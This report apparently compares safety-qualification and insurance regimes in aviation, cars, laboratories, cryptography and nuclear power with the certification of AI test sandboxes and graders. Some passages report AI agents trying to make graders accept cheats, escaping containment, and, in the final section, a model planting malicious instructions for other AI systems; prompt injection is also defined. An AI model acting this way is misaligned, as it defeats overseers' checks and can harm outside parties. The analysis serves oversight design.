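| Miss an error, where the team also relies on the tool to reduce other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the middle row exists because DO-178C relies on several layers of checking. A program that checks whether source code follows the coding rules is normally a TQL-5 tool. If the team also used its results to skip some later tests, a mistake by the tool would be less likely to be caught, so for level A or B software it would move up to TQL-4.

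The levels differ greatly in how much work they require. A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. The team also needs no evidence of how a TQL-5 tool was built. From TQL-4 upwards, the programs used to build or check the tool may need qualification too. Drone makers have complained that these requirements discourage useful tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replies that most tools are TQL-5 and that the standard looks more daunting than it is. The forum belongs to the bodies that wrote the standard, but TQL-5's 14 objectives support its case.

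DO-330 also divides the work of qualifying a tool between its developer and its user. The developer tests the tool against its specification. The user writes down what it needs from the tool, installs it and tests it in the setting where it will run. The qualification holds for one aircraft system, and another project has to justify its own use of the tool. If AI evaluators copied this arrangement, AISI could supply general evidence about Inspect, but METR and Apollo Research would each still have to test their own installations.

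By aviation's logic, an AI grader that only scores finished models would fall under TQL-4 or TQL-5, because it could fail to detect a danger but not introduce one. If a developer also used the grader to reward a model during training, the grader's errors could become part of the model's behaviour, and the grader would need to meet TQL-1 for the most critical uses. An evaluator that borrows a grader from a training team, or lends it one, would need to know which use the evidence for the grader covers.

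### Cars: would anyone notice the error?

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, appeared in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* explains that it adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. Carmakers commonly require their suppliers to comply by contract.

A team lists each use of a tool and the ways it could go wrong there. The team rates the tool's impact TI1 if a fault in the tool could neither put an error into the product nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tools used for testing are normally TI2. The team then rates how likely someone is to prevent or notice the tool's error, from TD1 (very likely) to TD3 (only by chance). The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

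| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL3 means that the team needs the most confidence in the tool, not that it already has it. TCL1 tools need no qualification, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*. The same tool can have different levels in different projects. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, notes that teams must also classify tools they wrote themselves. A similar rule would matter in AI testing, where evaluators write many of their own graders.

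A company can avoid some of this work by buying a certified tool. *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a set of 2013 slides from the German certifier TÜV SÜD, describes the conditions. A certificate applies only to the certified versions, and the company has to follow the manual. The company has to do its own classification for any use the manual doesn't list.

### An illustration: qualifying an automated grader

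This example illustrates how the method in ISO 26262 might carry over to AI evaluations, which the standard does not cover. Suppose a program reads transcripts of a model's cyber tests and marks each as safe or dangerous. The evaluator reports the totals, and nobody checks the transcripts. The program could miss a dangerous behaviour, so it is rated TI2. People would notice the mistake only by chance, so it is also rated TD3. Together, these ratings give TCL3.

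The evidence also depends on how much harm the final product could do. ISO 26262 rates this from A to D, with D for the most serious hazards. If the evaluator chose D, all four qualification methods would be available, but the standard would recommend two of them more strongly.

| Method | Strength of recommendation at D | Evidence for the grader | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from past use | Recommended | Records of the same version in comparable use, with its known errors | New models may cheat in new ways |
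| Assessment of the development process | Recommended | A review of how the team wrote, tested and changed the grader | If the grader is a language model, another company may have trained it |
| Validation | Highly recommended | Tests against written requirements, including abnormal inputs | Somebody must know the right answers |
| Development to a safety standard | Highly recommended | Proof that the team followed relevant parts of a standard | No safety standard fully fits software tools |

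TÜV SÜD lists similar difficulties for automotive tools. The tools change often, which weakens evidence from past use, and each new version may require another audit of the supplier. In 2013, TÜV SÜD knew of no automotive tool developed in full compliance with ISO 26262. A team can choose one method or combine several. Validation seems the most practical method for the grader.

The evaluator would first write down what the grader must detect, such as an attack on a system outside the test. It would then collect transcripts in which experts had confirmed this behaviour, and count how many the grader missed. By the rule of three, it would need 300 of these transcripts without a miss to claim a miss rate below 1%, or about 630 if its test plan allowed two misses. The evaluator would also test the grader on damaged logs, very long transcripts, and transcripts in which the model asks the grader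 for a good mark.

It could instead make the grader's errors easier to notice. TÜV SÜD shows how a tool can drop from TCL3 to TCL1 when a later step in the process would reliably catch its mistakes. For the grader, that step might be a person who also reads every transcript, which is expensive. Reading a sample is cheaper but catches fewer errors. Suppose the grader misses ten dangerous transcripts and reviewers read a random tenth of all transcripts. They would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, which would reveal that the grader has a fault, but on average they would find only one. A second language model could read every transcript, but it might miss the same things as the first.

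This method would be a poor guide to containment, because ISO 26262 classifies a tool by whether it could make the product unsafe, whereas a sandbox can harm people outside the test while it is still running. A sandbox with an open route to the internet might not affect a test's score, so someone who applied the car industry's criterion literally would rate it TI1 and require no qualification. Evaluators who borrowed the method would also have to ask whether a tool could cause harm directly.

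### Flight simulators: equipment with a licence of its own

In 1980 the FAA began to let airlines do more of their pilot training and checking in simulators, up to 100% in the best devices. The FAA had written its technical rules for large airlines, so other operators needed exemptions, which became difficult to manage. Its *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) gathered the requirements into one set of rules, known as Part 60. The agency said the rules largely codified existing practice. After companies objected to the cost, it replaced its proposed quality assurance programme with a cheaper one.

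eCFR (2006), the US government's online edition of its regulations, contains the current text under the same title. The airline or training company responsible for a simulator, called its sponsor, applies for a particular level. A pilot qualified on the real aircraft flies the simulator and confirms that it handles like the aircraft. Engineers compare its responses with measurements from the manufacturer's test flights. If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a statement that names the aircraft, the configuration and any tasks the approval leaves out. A higher level earns more training credit, so a sponsor can buy a simple device and use it for a limited purpose.

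To keep the approval current, the sponsor must repeat the objective tests every year and complete a functional check within the 24 hours before use. Instructors record every fault in a log. When a part is missing or broken, nobody may use the simulator for tasks that need that part, and the sponsor normally has 30 days to repair it. The simulator automatically loses its qualification if the sponsor misses an inspection or moves the device to another location, even a nearby one.

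A flight simulator's sponsor must notify the FAA before changing how the simulator performs, and can go ahead if it hears nothing for 21 days. This rule could suit AI evaluators, who change their software often, because a slow regulator would delay them by three weeks at most. But it would also let a dangerous change through whenever the regulator was too busy to read the notice.

A simulator normally keeps the standard under which it first qualified, but the FAA can override this for safety reasons. In 2009, 50 people died in the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, whose crew had responded wrongly to a stall warning. Congress then required better stall training, but many simulators did not reproduce a full stall accurately. Under the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), sponsors could use a simulator for specified training tasks after March 2019 only if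 it had passed a new evaluation. The simulators had not changed, but pilots now needed them for harder training. AISI's decision about internet access became outdated in the same way.

Part 60 also lets the FAA approve a simulator for a new aircraft for up to two years, based on predicted data and a limited number of test flights. The sponsor must apply again once the manufacturer has released its final data. An evaluator could use provisional approval in the same way for a test of a new AI ability.

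The FAA's flight simulator programme has grown much faster than its staff. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the number of simulators under FAA oversight rose from 190 in 1990 to 1,181 in 2025, while the programme's staff rose from 23 to 25. Each employee now covers about 47 simulators, up from about eight. The FAA has responded by extending the time between evaluations from 12 months to as many as 36 for simulators with a good record. Two of the ten sponsors that GAO interviewed raised possible safety problems with the longer intervals. GAO also found that the programme lacked some of the skills it needs to write standards. The FAA charges for its work on simulators abroad, according to its *Qualification of Flight Simulation Training Devices Located Outside the United States* (2010), and fees might help an AI scheme to grow with demand.

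Simulator approval works well partly because test pilots have measured the real aircraft. An evaluator that builds an imitation company network could compare it with a few real ones, or see whether human experts break in at the same rate as they do elsewhere, but the evaluator has no full record of how a new AI model attacks real companies. An approval of the network's realism would therefore be less certain than the FAA's approval of a simulator.

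### Good Laboratory Practice: rules after a scandal

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) tested chemicals and drugs on animals for manufacturers, who used the results to show regulators that their products were safe. Rosner and Markowitz write in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* that IBT conducted about 22,000 studies, 35% to 40% of all toxicology tests in private US laboratories. In the 1970s, investigators discovered that IBT had invented or falsified results. Courts later convicted employees of IBT and of Monsanto, one of its customers.

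So many companies had used IBT that its fraud put many products in doubt at once. ENSSER, an association of scientists critical of industry testing, puts the share at 15% of all pesticides used in the United States. Irregular's honest and much smaller mistake affected several AI developers in the same way.

FDA inspections in the 1970s showed that laboratories other than IBT had also failed to follow acceptable practice in some studies of drugs and other regulated products. The agency issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979.

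The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) regulates how laboratories work. Each study needs a written plan and one responsible director. Staff must calibrate their measuring equipment and record each calibration. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work and reports to management. The laboratory must also keep its original data so that an inspector can reconstruct the study. An AI evaluator could adopt most of these rules without new science, and a study with missing logs would then fail for that reason alone.

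US laboratories do not need a certificate before they start work. The FDA inspects them and can reject a study, or disqualify a laboratory if its violations made studies unreliable and milder measures would not be enough. A company that dismisses a laboratory partway through a study for a product application has to tell the FDA. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to quietly replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

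By 1984 inspectors had found that a large majority of toxicology laboratories were following the rules, and the FDA proposed to make them less burdensome. But the rules have not ended fraud. In the early 1990s, investigators found that Craven Laboratories, a Texas company that tested for pesticide residues, had falsified data. ENSSER also argues that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee good science. This is correct, because a laboratory can keep perfect records of a badly designed experiment. The rules do make it easier to find out what a laboratory did, which is useful when a score is in doubt.

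### FIPS 140: accredited laboratories and long queues

A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts data and protects the keys. US law requires federal agencies to protect sensitive data with modules that meet a government standard, FIPS 140. NIST published the first version in 1994 and set up a validation programme with the Canadian government in 1995.

The maker of a module pays an independent laboratory to test it. NIST's accreditation programme has already checked that the laboratory is competent, using ISO/IEC 17025 and extra requirements for cryptography. The laboratory sends its report to the validation programme, where government reviewers examine it before issuing a certificate. The maker also pays a fee for this review. This separation means that the laboratory, whose customer is the maker, does not make the final decision.

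In an early survey of 164 modules, NIST reported that laboratory tests had found security flaws in about half. Makers were able to correct the flaws before the modules went on sale to the government.

But approval is slow. By the early 2020s, a maker could wait more than a year for the government's review after the laboratory finished its work. A certificate covers one version of the module in the environments where the laboratory tested it. If the maker repairs a security flaw, the new version may need another review, so an agency may have to choose between an approved version with a known flaw and a repaired one without approval. NIST has introduced faster routes for minor changes and urgent repairs, temporary certificates to reduce the queue, and a project to automate more of the testing.

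The cost of a new review can discourage repairs. In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed that one of the random-number generators in their validated module could not work at all, although it had passed the required tests. The correction was small, but they decided not to make it because changing a validated module was expensive and nobody could have been using the broken generator. That decision did little harm, but it would be dangerous if the same incentive led an evaluator to leave a hole in its sandbox to protect a certificate.

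A one-year queue would make certification useless for much AI testing, because an evaluator that updates its harness every month would have updated it 12 times before the submitted version was certified. The evaluator might accept the delay for the parts that change least, such as the virtual machines and the network rules, and use a lighter process for everything else.

### The PIP case: a certifier that missed a fraud

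The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received its implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison.

Since 1993, EU law had required an outside certifier to check the makers of such devices. Each maker chose and paid its own certifier. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a different company from TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and design documents, and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance. Mas told the police that his staff had hidden the evidence before the inspectors came.

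Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel. German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a certifier's duties were. In February 2017 the court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out whether it did.

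The court added that the purpose of certification was to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a certifier owed them compensation. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June. In France, the Paris court of appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. These different results for the same certifier suggest that a sandbox certifier's liability would also be uncertain. If a model attacked someone's server, the owner might argue that the sandbox's certificate existed to protect outsiders like them.

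The EU has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices at least once every five years and to test samples. Announced inspections could also miss problems in AI testing, even if nobody intends to deceive. Engineers may close extra connections the day before an inspection and reopen them the day after because a test needs them. An automatic daily comparison with the approved configuration would reveal this, provided the evaluator could not switch it off.

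In most of these schemes the inspected company pays for the inspection, yet laboratories still found flaws in half the cryptographic modules. The PIP case shows that this arrangement is dangerous when the certifier also has narrow duties and little to lose. An insurer that inspects a risk has more to lose, because it pays for the losses. Checking for deliberate deception is expensive, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes audits that could rule it out at an AI company as not yet feasible.

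### When the test subject looks for weaknesses

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a US organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, notes that a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books, whereas an AI system keeps changing. It concludes that the institutions of older professions would transfer well to AI but their technical methods mostly would not. Constant change is less of a problem for a sandbox, which the evaluator controls.

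A more serious difference is that most qualified tools are not used on anything that tries to defeat them. An aircraft's source code does not look for bugs in the program that checks it, and a trainee pilot has nothing to gain by breaking out of the simulator. OpenAI's agents, however, spent days trying to make a scoring program accept their cheats.

A tool's record in ordinary use is much weaker evidence of how it will perform in the tests that matter most, where agents may try to exploit it. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a grader give full marks for a wrong answer. A validation test with 300 random inputs has about a 3% chance of finding the fault. Agents that try 30,000 random inputs have about a 95% chance, and agents that can read the grader's code may need only a few attempts.

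Some older industries have faced a milder form of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. The laboratories' instruments were accurate, but the results did not apply to normal driving. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and the EU later made road tests part of its approval process. Volkswagen's case was milder because people had written the software to cheat in one specific way, whereas an AI model may find a way that nobody planned.

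Security testing is closer to what an evaluator needs, because it assumes an attacker. At the higher levels of FIPS 140, a hardware module must detect tampering and erase its secret keys. The Common Criteria go further by having testers try to break into the product and rate how strong an attacker it can resist, from basic to high. The rating depends on the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge an attack would need.

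For a sandbox, this would tie approval to the strength of the model inside it. A sandbox that had resisted moderately strong attackers would need a new review before an evaluator used it to test a stronger model, even if the sandbox had not changed.

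## When has insurance made dangerous industries safer?

An insurer saves money when its customers have fewer accidents, so it has a reason to look for dangers. But insurance also gives those customers less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Whether an industry becomes safer depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a factory has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $10 million of damage to its neighbours. A safety device that costs $40,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $50,000 of expected damage a year. The device is worth its price, but the factory may not buy it.

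| The factory's situation | What the device saves the factory each year | Does it buy the device? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and enough money to pay for all the damage | $50,000 | Yes |
| Insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Insurance with a premium that falls with the risk | $50,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, and only $2 million to lose | $10,000 | No |

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls a company like the one in the last row judgment-proof, because it cannot pay more than it owns. An insurer could correct its incentives by charging for the full $10 million risk. But full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year, and the uninsured company expects to pay only $20,000 a year in damages, so it will probably not buy the policy unless a law or a customer requires it.

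Insurers can reduce risk in several ways. They can inspect a factory before offering cover, charge less if it has a safety device, or make the device a condition of the policy. After an accident, they can investigate the cause and warn other customers with the same equipment. They can also refuse to insure the factory, which may force it to close if its lenders insist on cover. Otherwise, it may keep operating uninsured, with the danger still present.

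### Boilers and electrical fires

Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. In April 1865, boilers on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* blew up, and more than 1,000 people died. The next year, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

The company sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterward. If the boiler was unsafe at the first inspection, they demanded repairs or refused coverage. A careless inspection could cost the company a claim, so it spent a large share of its premiums on inspectors. It also published records of explosions and wrote specifications for building safer boilers.

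Several hundred boilers a year were still exploding in the United States in the early 1900s. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. A crack hidden in a seam caused the explosion, and an ordinary inspection could easily miss such a crack. Massachusetts introduced legal rules for boilers in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, which many states adopted.

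Explosions became much rarer in the following decades, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to insurers. Manufacturers were also using better steel and replacing riveted seams with welded ones, and electric motors were replacing many small steam engines. A lower explosion rate among insured boilers would not prove that insurance made them safer, because the company refused to insure the worst ones.

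Fire insurers paid for a shared testing laboratory. They were worried about the electric lighting at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, and an electrical inspector called William Merrill came to examine the wiring. In 1894 he used insurers' money to open a small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested products such as wires and fire doors, and published lists of those that passed. Insurers favoured buildings that used listed products, so manufacturers had a reason to submit theirs for testing. Because insurers shared the laboratory, none had to pay alone for research that would help its competitors.

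Fire insurers also influenced the law. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, according to CSIS, and state and local governments still adopt its model codes. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set premiums accordingly. The effects of insurance are hard to separate from those of building codes because insurers helped write the codes.

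### Better evidence from fuel tanks and oil wells

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives insurers some of the credit for two large safety improvements in the United States. After states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, helped by crash tests that insurers funded. Both are weak evidence that insurance improved safety, because so much else changed, including machinery, roads and medicine. Trout's 2025 paper cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.

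Petrol stations provide a better test. US law requires owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks, and many states set up funds that charged owners about the same regardless of their tanks' condition. In the 1990s, Michigan's fund stopped covering new leaks, which left owners to buy private insurance that cost more for older and riskier tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White estimated in 2011 that this kind of switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced tanks that were likely to leak. Premiums tied to risk evidently worked better than a flat charge, but the study did not compare insured owners with uninsured ones.

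In 2001, Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post bonds, in which a guarantor promises to pay if the producer does not clean up its wells. Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small ones that were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution then fell sharply. This is good evidence that financial requirements can reduce the harm done by judgment-proof companies, which have too few assets to pay for the damage they cause, partly by removing those that no guarantor will back.

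Trout also reports that insurance for small, frequent pollution had little effect or made matters worse. He concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm from rare, very large accidents that hurt people outside the company. A serious containment failure would be an accident of this kind.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, US power companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers were unwilling to cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor owners to have insurance and limited what they could owe the public. Two associations that later became American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, limited their first policies to $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, but reactor owners have since taken over that layer of coverage.

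The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the amounts as of July 2025 in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
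| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress would decide whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

By law, the primary layer must be as large as private insurers will offer at a reasonable price and on reasonable terms, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023). The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident causes more damage than the primary layer covers, and then they share the excess equally per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

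For example, if an accident caused $5 billion of damage, American Nuclear Insurers would pay the first $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion would be split equally among 95 reactors, at about $47 million each, so the owner at fault would pay no more per reactor than the other owners. The money could take years to arrive, because owners can pay in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society. If the damage were $30 billion, the three layers would provide about $16.3 billion. The liability cap would protect the owner from the other $13.7 billion, and victims would depend on Congress to pay it.

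The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania partly tested the scheme. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the $140 million available in the first layer. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

The damage to the plant itself was a bigger financial problem. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, more than three times the owner's property insurance. In 1980, power companies formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by the organisations it insures. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site so that owners can pay for a clean-up, and only NEIL provides it.

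NEIL has a loss-prevention department with its own nuclear engineers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. NEIL can also charge members up to ten times their annual premium after heavy losses, though it has never done so. Each member therefore has a financial reason to want NEIL to be strict with the others.

The industry also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident. Its teams, which include staff from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (the best) to 5. Chief executives hear one another's ratings at a private meeting, and few want to announce a bad one. According to industry accounts, NEIL requires INPO membership for cover and charges lower premiums for better-rated plants. INPO keeps its ratings private, so outsiders cannot tell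 how large the discounts are or whether they change anyone's behaviour.

American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants itself and adds a surcharge if it finds one riskier than normal. Trout reports that the insurer's scores correlate with INPO's safety index and with the NRC's findings. This suggests that the inspectors are noticing real differences between plants, though inspectors with similar training may miss the same things.

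Critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten while output per plant has risen, and Trout considers insurers an important reason. But after 1979 the NRC also tightened its rules, operators received better training, and companies learned that well-run plants earned more money. Insurers probably helped, but this evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

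The evidence that insurers understood the risk is stronger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Trout dates their accuracy to the 1970s, which matters because premiums set after the Three Mile Island accident would be weaker evidence that they understood the risk.

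Even so, private insurers have not become willing to cover much more of the risk. The 1957 limit of $60 million would be nearly $700 million in today's money, more than the current limit of $500 million.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap is a subsidy because reactor owners pay nothing for the risk of damage above about $16 billion, which falls on taxpayers or victims instead. The subsidy's value depends on the chance of an accident much worse than any the United States has had. For example, an accident costing $100 billion would leave about $84 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth about $840,000 a year per reactor, rising to $8.4 million if the chance is one in 10,000.

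Published estimates differ by a similar amount. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

Defenders of the Price-Anderson Act reply that liability would be limited even without it, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. Some plants belong to limited liability companies, whose insurance arrangements GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examines. The Act lets victims of an accident at such a plant draw on money from the whole industry, when they might otherwise receive only the company's insurance and the value of a ruined power station.

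This is a good argument about compensation, but it does not show that the cap has no drawbacks. A large company with assets to lose would have more reason to prevent a catastrophe if it owed the full amount. The cap is a subsidy, and in exchange the public gets a larger and more reliable fund than it would probably have had otherwise.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a harder case because the hazard changes more quickly and attackers respond to defences. Insurers began with long questionnaires and few records of past losses, since many companies did not report attacks. Many insured companies can also suffer losses at the same time. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread around the world from Ukrainian accounting software and cost about $10 billion, of which insurers covered about $3 billion.

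Even that year, US cyber insurers' losses were 32.4% of their premiums, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. Trout takes this as evidence that they priced the risk well overall, though he notes that low coverage limits and exclusions for catastrophes also helped. But their profits are weak evidence that customers became more secure, because an insurer that charges enough can make money even if the level of danger stays the same.

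Cyber insurance losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and premiums then rose too. Trout blames the pandemic, when the sudden shift to remote work exposed companies to attack. Insurers have since agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that looks for intruders on each computer. Many now also scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. CSIS, however, says that cyber insurance matured over about 20 years without developing the means to verify customers' security.

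Both descriptions could be right, because a scan from outside can find a server with a known flaw but cannot easily show how staff use their passwords. Such a scan would be even less useful for an AI sandbox, where the main danger is that the AI could get out.

Studies of insurers' conduct are mostly discouraging. In 2021, Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that new data and technology had little, and largely symbolic, effect on insurers' behaviour. Other research has found that insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop breach investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. The lawyers do this to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Withholding the findings lowers the likely cost of a lawsuit but leaves the company less able to prevent the next attack.

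Trout accepts that this happens but thinks laws requiring companies to disclose breaches reduce it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance and doubt that liability is the best way to make AI safer. The evidence on both sides is mostly about what insurers do and does not establish how many breaches they have prevented.

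AI testing could have the same problem with lawyers. After a containment failure, an evaluator's insurer might prefer a short private report, while other evaluators would need the details to check their own sandboxes. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published accounts of their failures in 2026, and insurance would do harm if it made such accounts rarer.

### Can insurers replace regulators?

The modern argument for insurers as regulators owes much to Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers are often better than governments at collecting the information that safety rules require, and could give people better incentives to be careful. Insurers also compete with one another and lose money when they misjudge a risk. A shorter version from the Cato Institute adds that government regulators are not paid for performance. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of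 home buyers, most of whom cannot judge how well a house would survive a storm. A review on Jotwell, a website for legal scholarship, welcomed the argument but noted that some of its claims had yet to be tested.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this account is too optimistic. They argue that insurance makes customers less careful, and that insurers' conditions mostly just recover some of the lost care. Insurance would count as a form of regulation only if it made customers safer than they would be without it.

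They also doubt that competing insurers have enough reason to invest in prevention. If one insurer spends $1 million discovering how to prevent a type of accident, a rival can wait for the first insurer's customers to become safer and then offer them cheaper policies. Fire insurers avoided this problem by sharing a laboratory, and nuclear insurers avoid it because each type of required cover has only one supplier.

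The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trout accepts that insurance often produces moral hazard, but argues that it can still help where companies were already too careless. He also reports that the sceptics think specialist insurers can be effective. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though his paper also describes many failures. Abraham and Schwarcz seem right about ordinary business insurance, where an insurer has thousands of customers and little time for each. The case for insurers is stronger where a specialist covers a few dangerous sites and would suffer badly from one accident.

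Another objection is that insurers are unelected and, as CSIS notes, need not consider public interests beyond their own losses. An insurer might sensibly refuse to cover a risky test that the public needs, such as a check on whether a new model can attack hospitals.

### How AI testing compares

The more successful cases have several conditions in common, although none has all of them to the same degree.

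| Condition | Boilers | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can see the hazard before an accident | Usually | Usually | Partly | Yes for open connections, no for unknown flaws |
| Some precautions are known to work | Yes | Yes | Yes, but attackers adapt | Yes, such as removing internet access |
| The insurer could lose a lot on one customer | Yes | Yes | Only on large policies | Not under a policy with a low limit or an AI exclusion |
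| Customers need cover to operate | Increasingly, as states required inspections | Yes, by law | Sometimes, under contracts | No general requirement |
| The insurer benefits from its own prevention work | Largely, as a specialist | Yes | Often not | No established specialist insurer yet |
| It is clear who is liable | Usually | Yes | Often disputed | Mostly untested in court |

Frontier AI testing meets the technical conditions better than the commercial ones. The small number of evaluators makes it harder for an insurer to spread its losses, but it would let a specialist insurer get to know each evaluator, which would help prevent losses.

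An insurer has more reason to pay for prevention when the policy limit is high. Suppose a $50,000 inspection would reduce an evaluator's chance of a claim for the full limit from 1% to 0.4% a year. The inspection would save the insurer $60,000 in expected claims on a $10 million policy, which is more than it costs, but only $6,000 on a $1 million policy. For the smaller policy, a sensible insurer would send a questionnaire instead.

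## What would a certificate for an AI test environment have to check?

An insurer or certifier would have to decide what its inspectors should check in a sandbox. Agencies in the UK, the US and Australia published useful material on this between 1 October and 12 November 2026. AISI described the changes it had made after its own incident, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then issued ten practices for handling incidents while organisations train or test AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate followed with *Securing AI testing environments*.

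| | AISI's account, 1 October | US practices, 16 October | Australian guidance, 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Others doing similar tests | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision | Leaders who authorise tests of AI cyber abilities, and their technical teams |
| Main concern | Agents that act against real people during a test | Agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take | Agents that reach systems, networks or resources without permission |
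| Covers training as well as testing | No | Yes | No |
| Status | One institute's report on itself | Voluntary | Guidance |

The US agencies want to prevent what they call an "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system, but in a control incident the AI system is the source of the harm, as National Law Review explains, because an agent has broken the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable risk of becoming an incident.

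The definition leaves out actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, for example through a prompt injection, which is text planted where an agent will read it and treat it as an order. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises this omission. The distinction may help an investigator find the cause of an incident, but a certificate should cover every containment failure, because the owner of a damaged server suffers the same loss whether or not the agent was tricked. The distinction can also be hard to apply. In AISI's incident, according to CyberScoop, Mythos 5 left malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. A second agent that obeyed them would arguably be following an adversary's instructions, so its actions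 might fall outside the definition.

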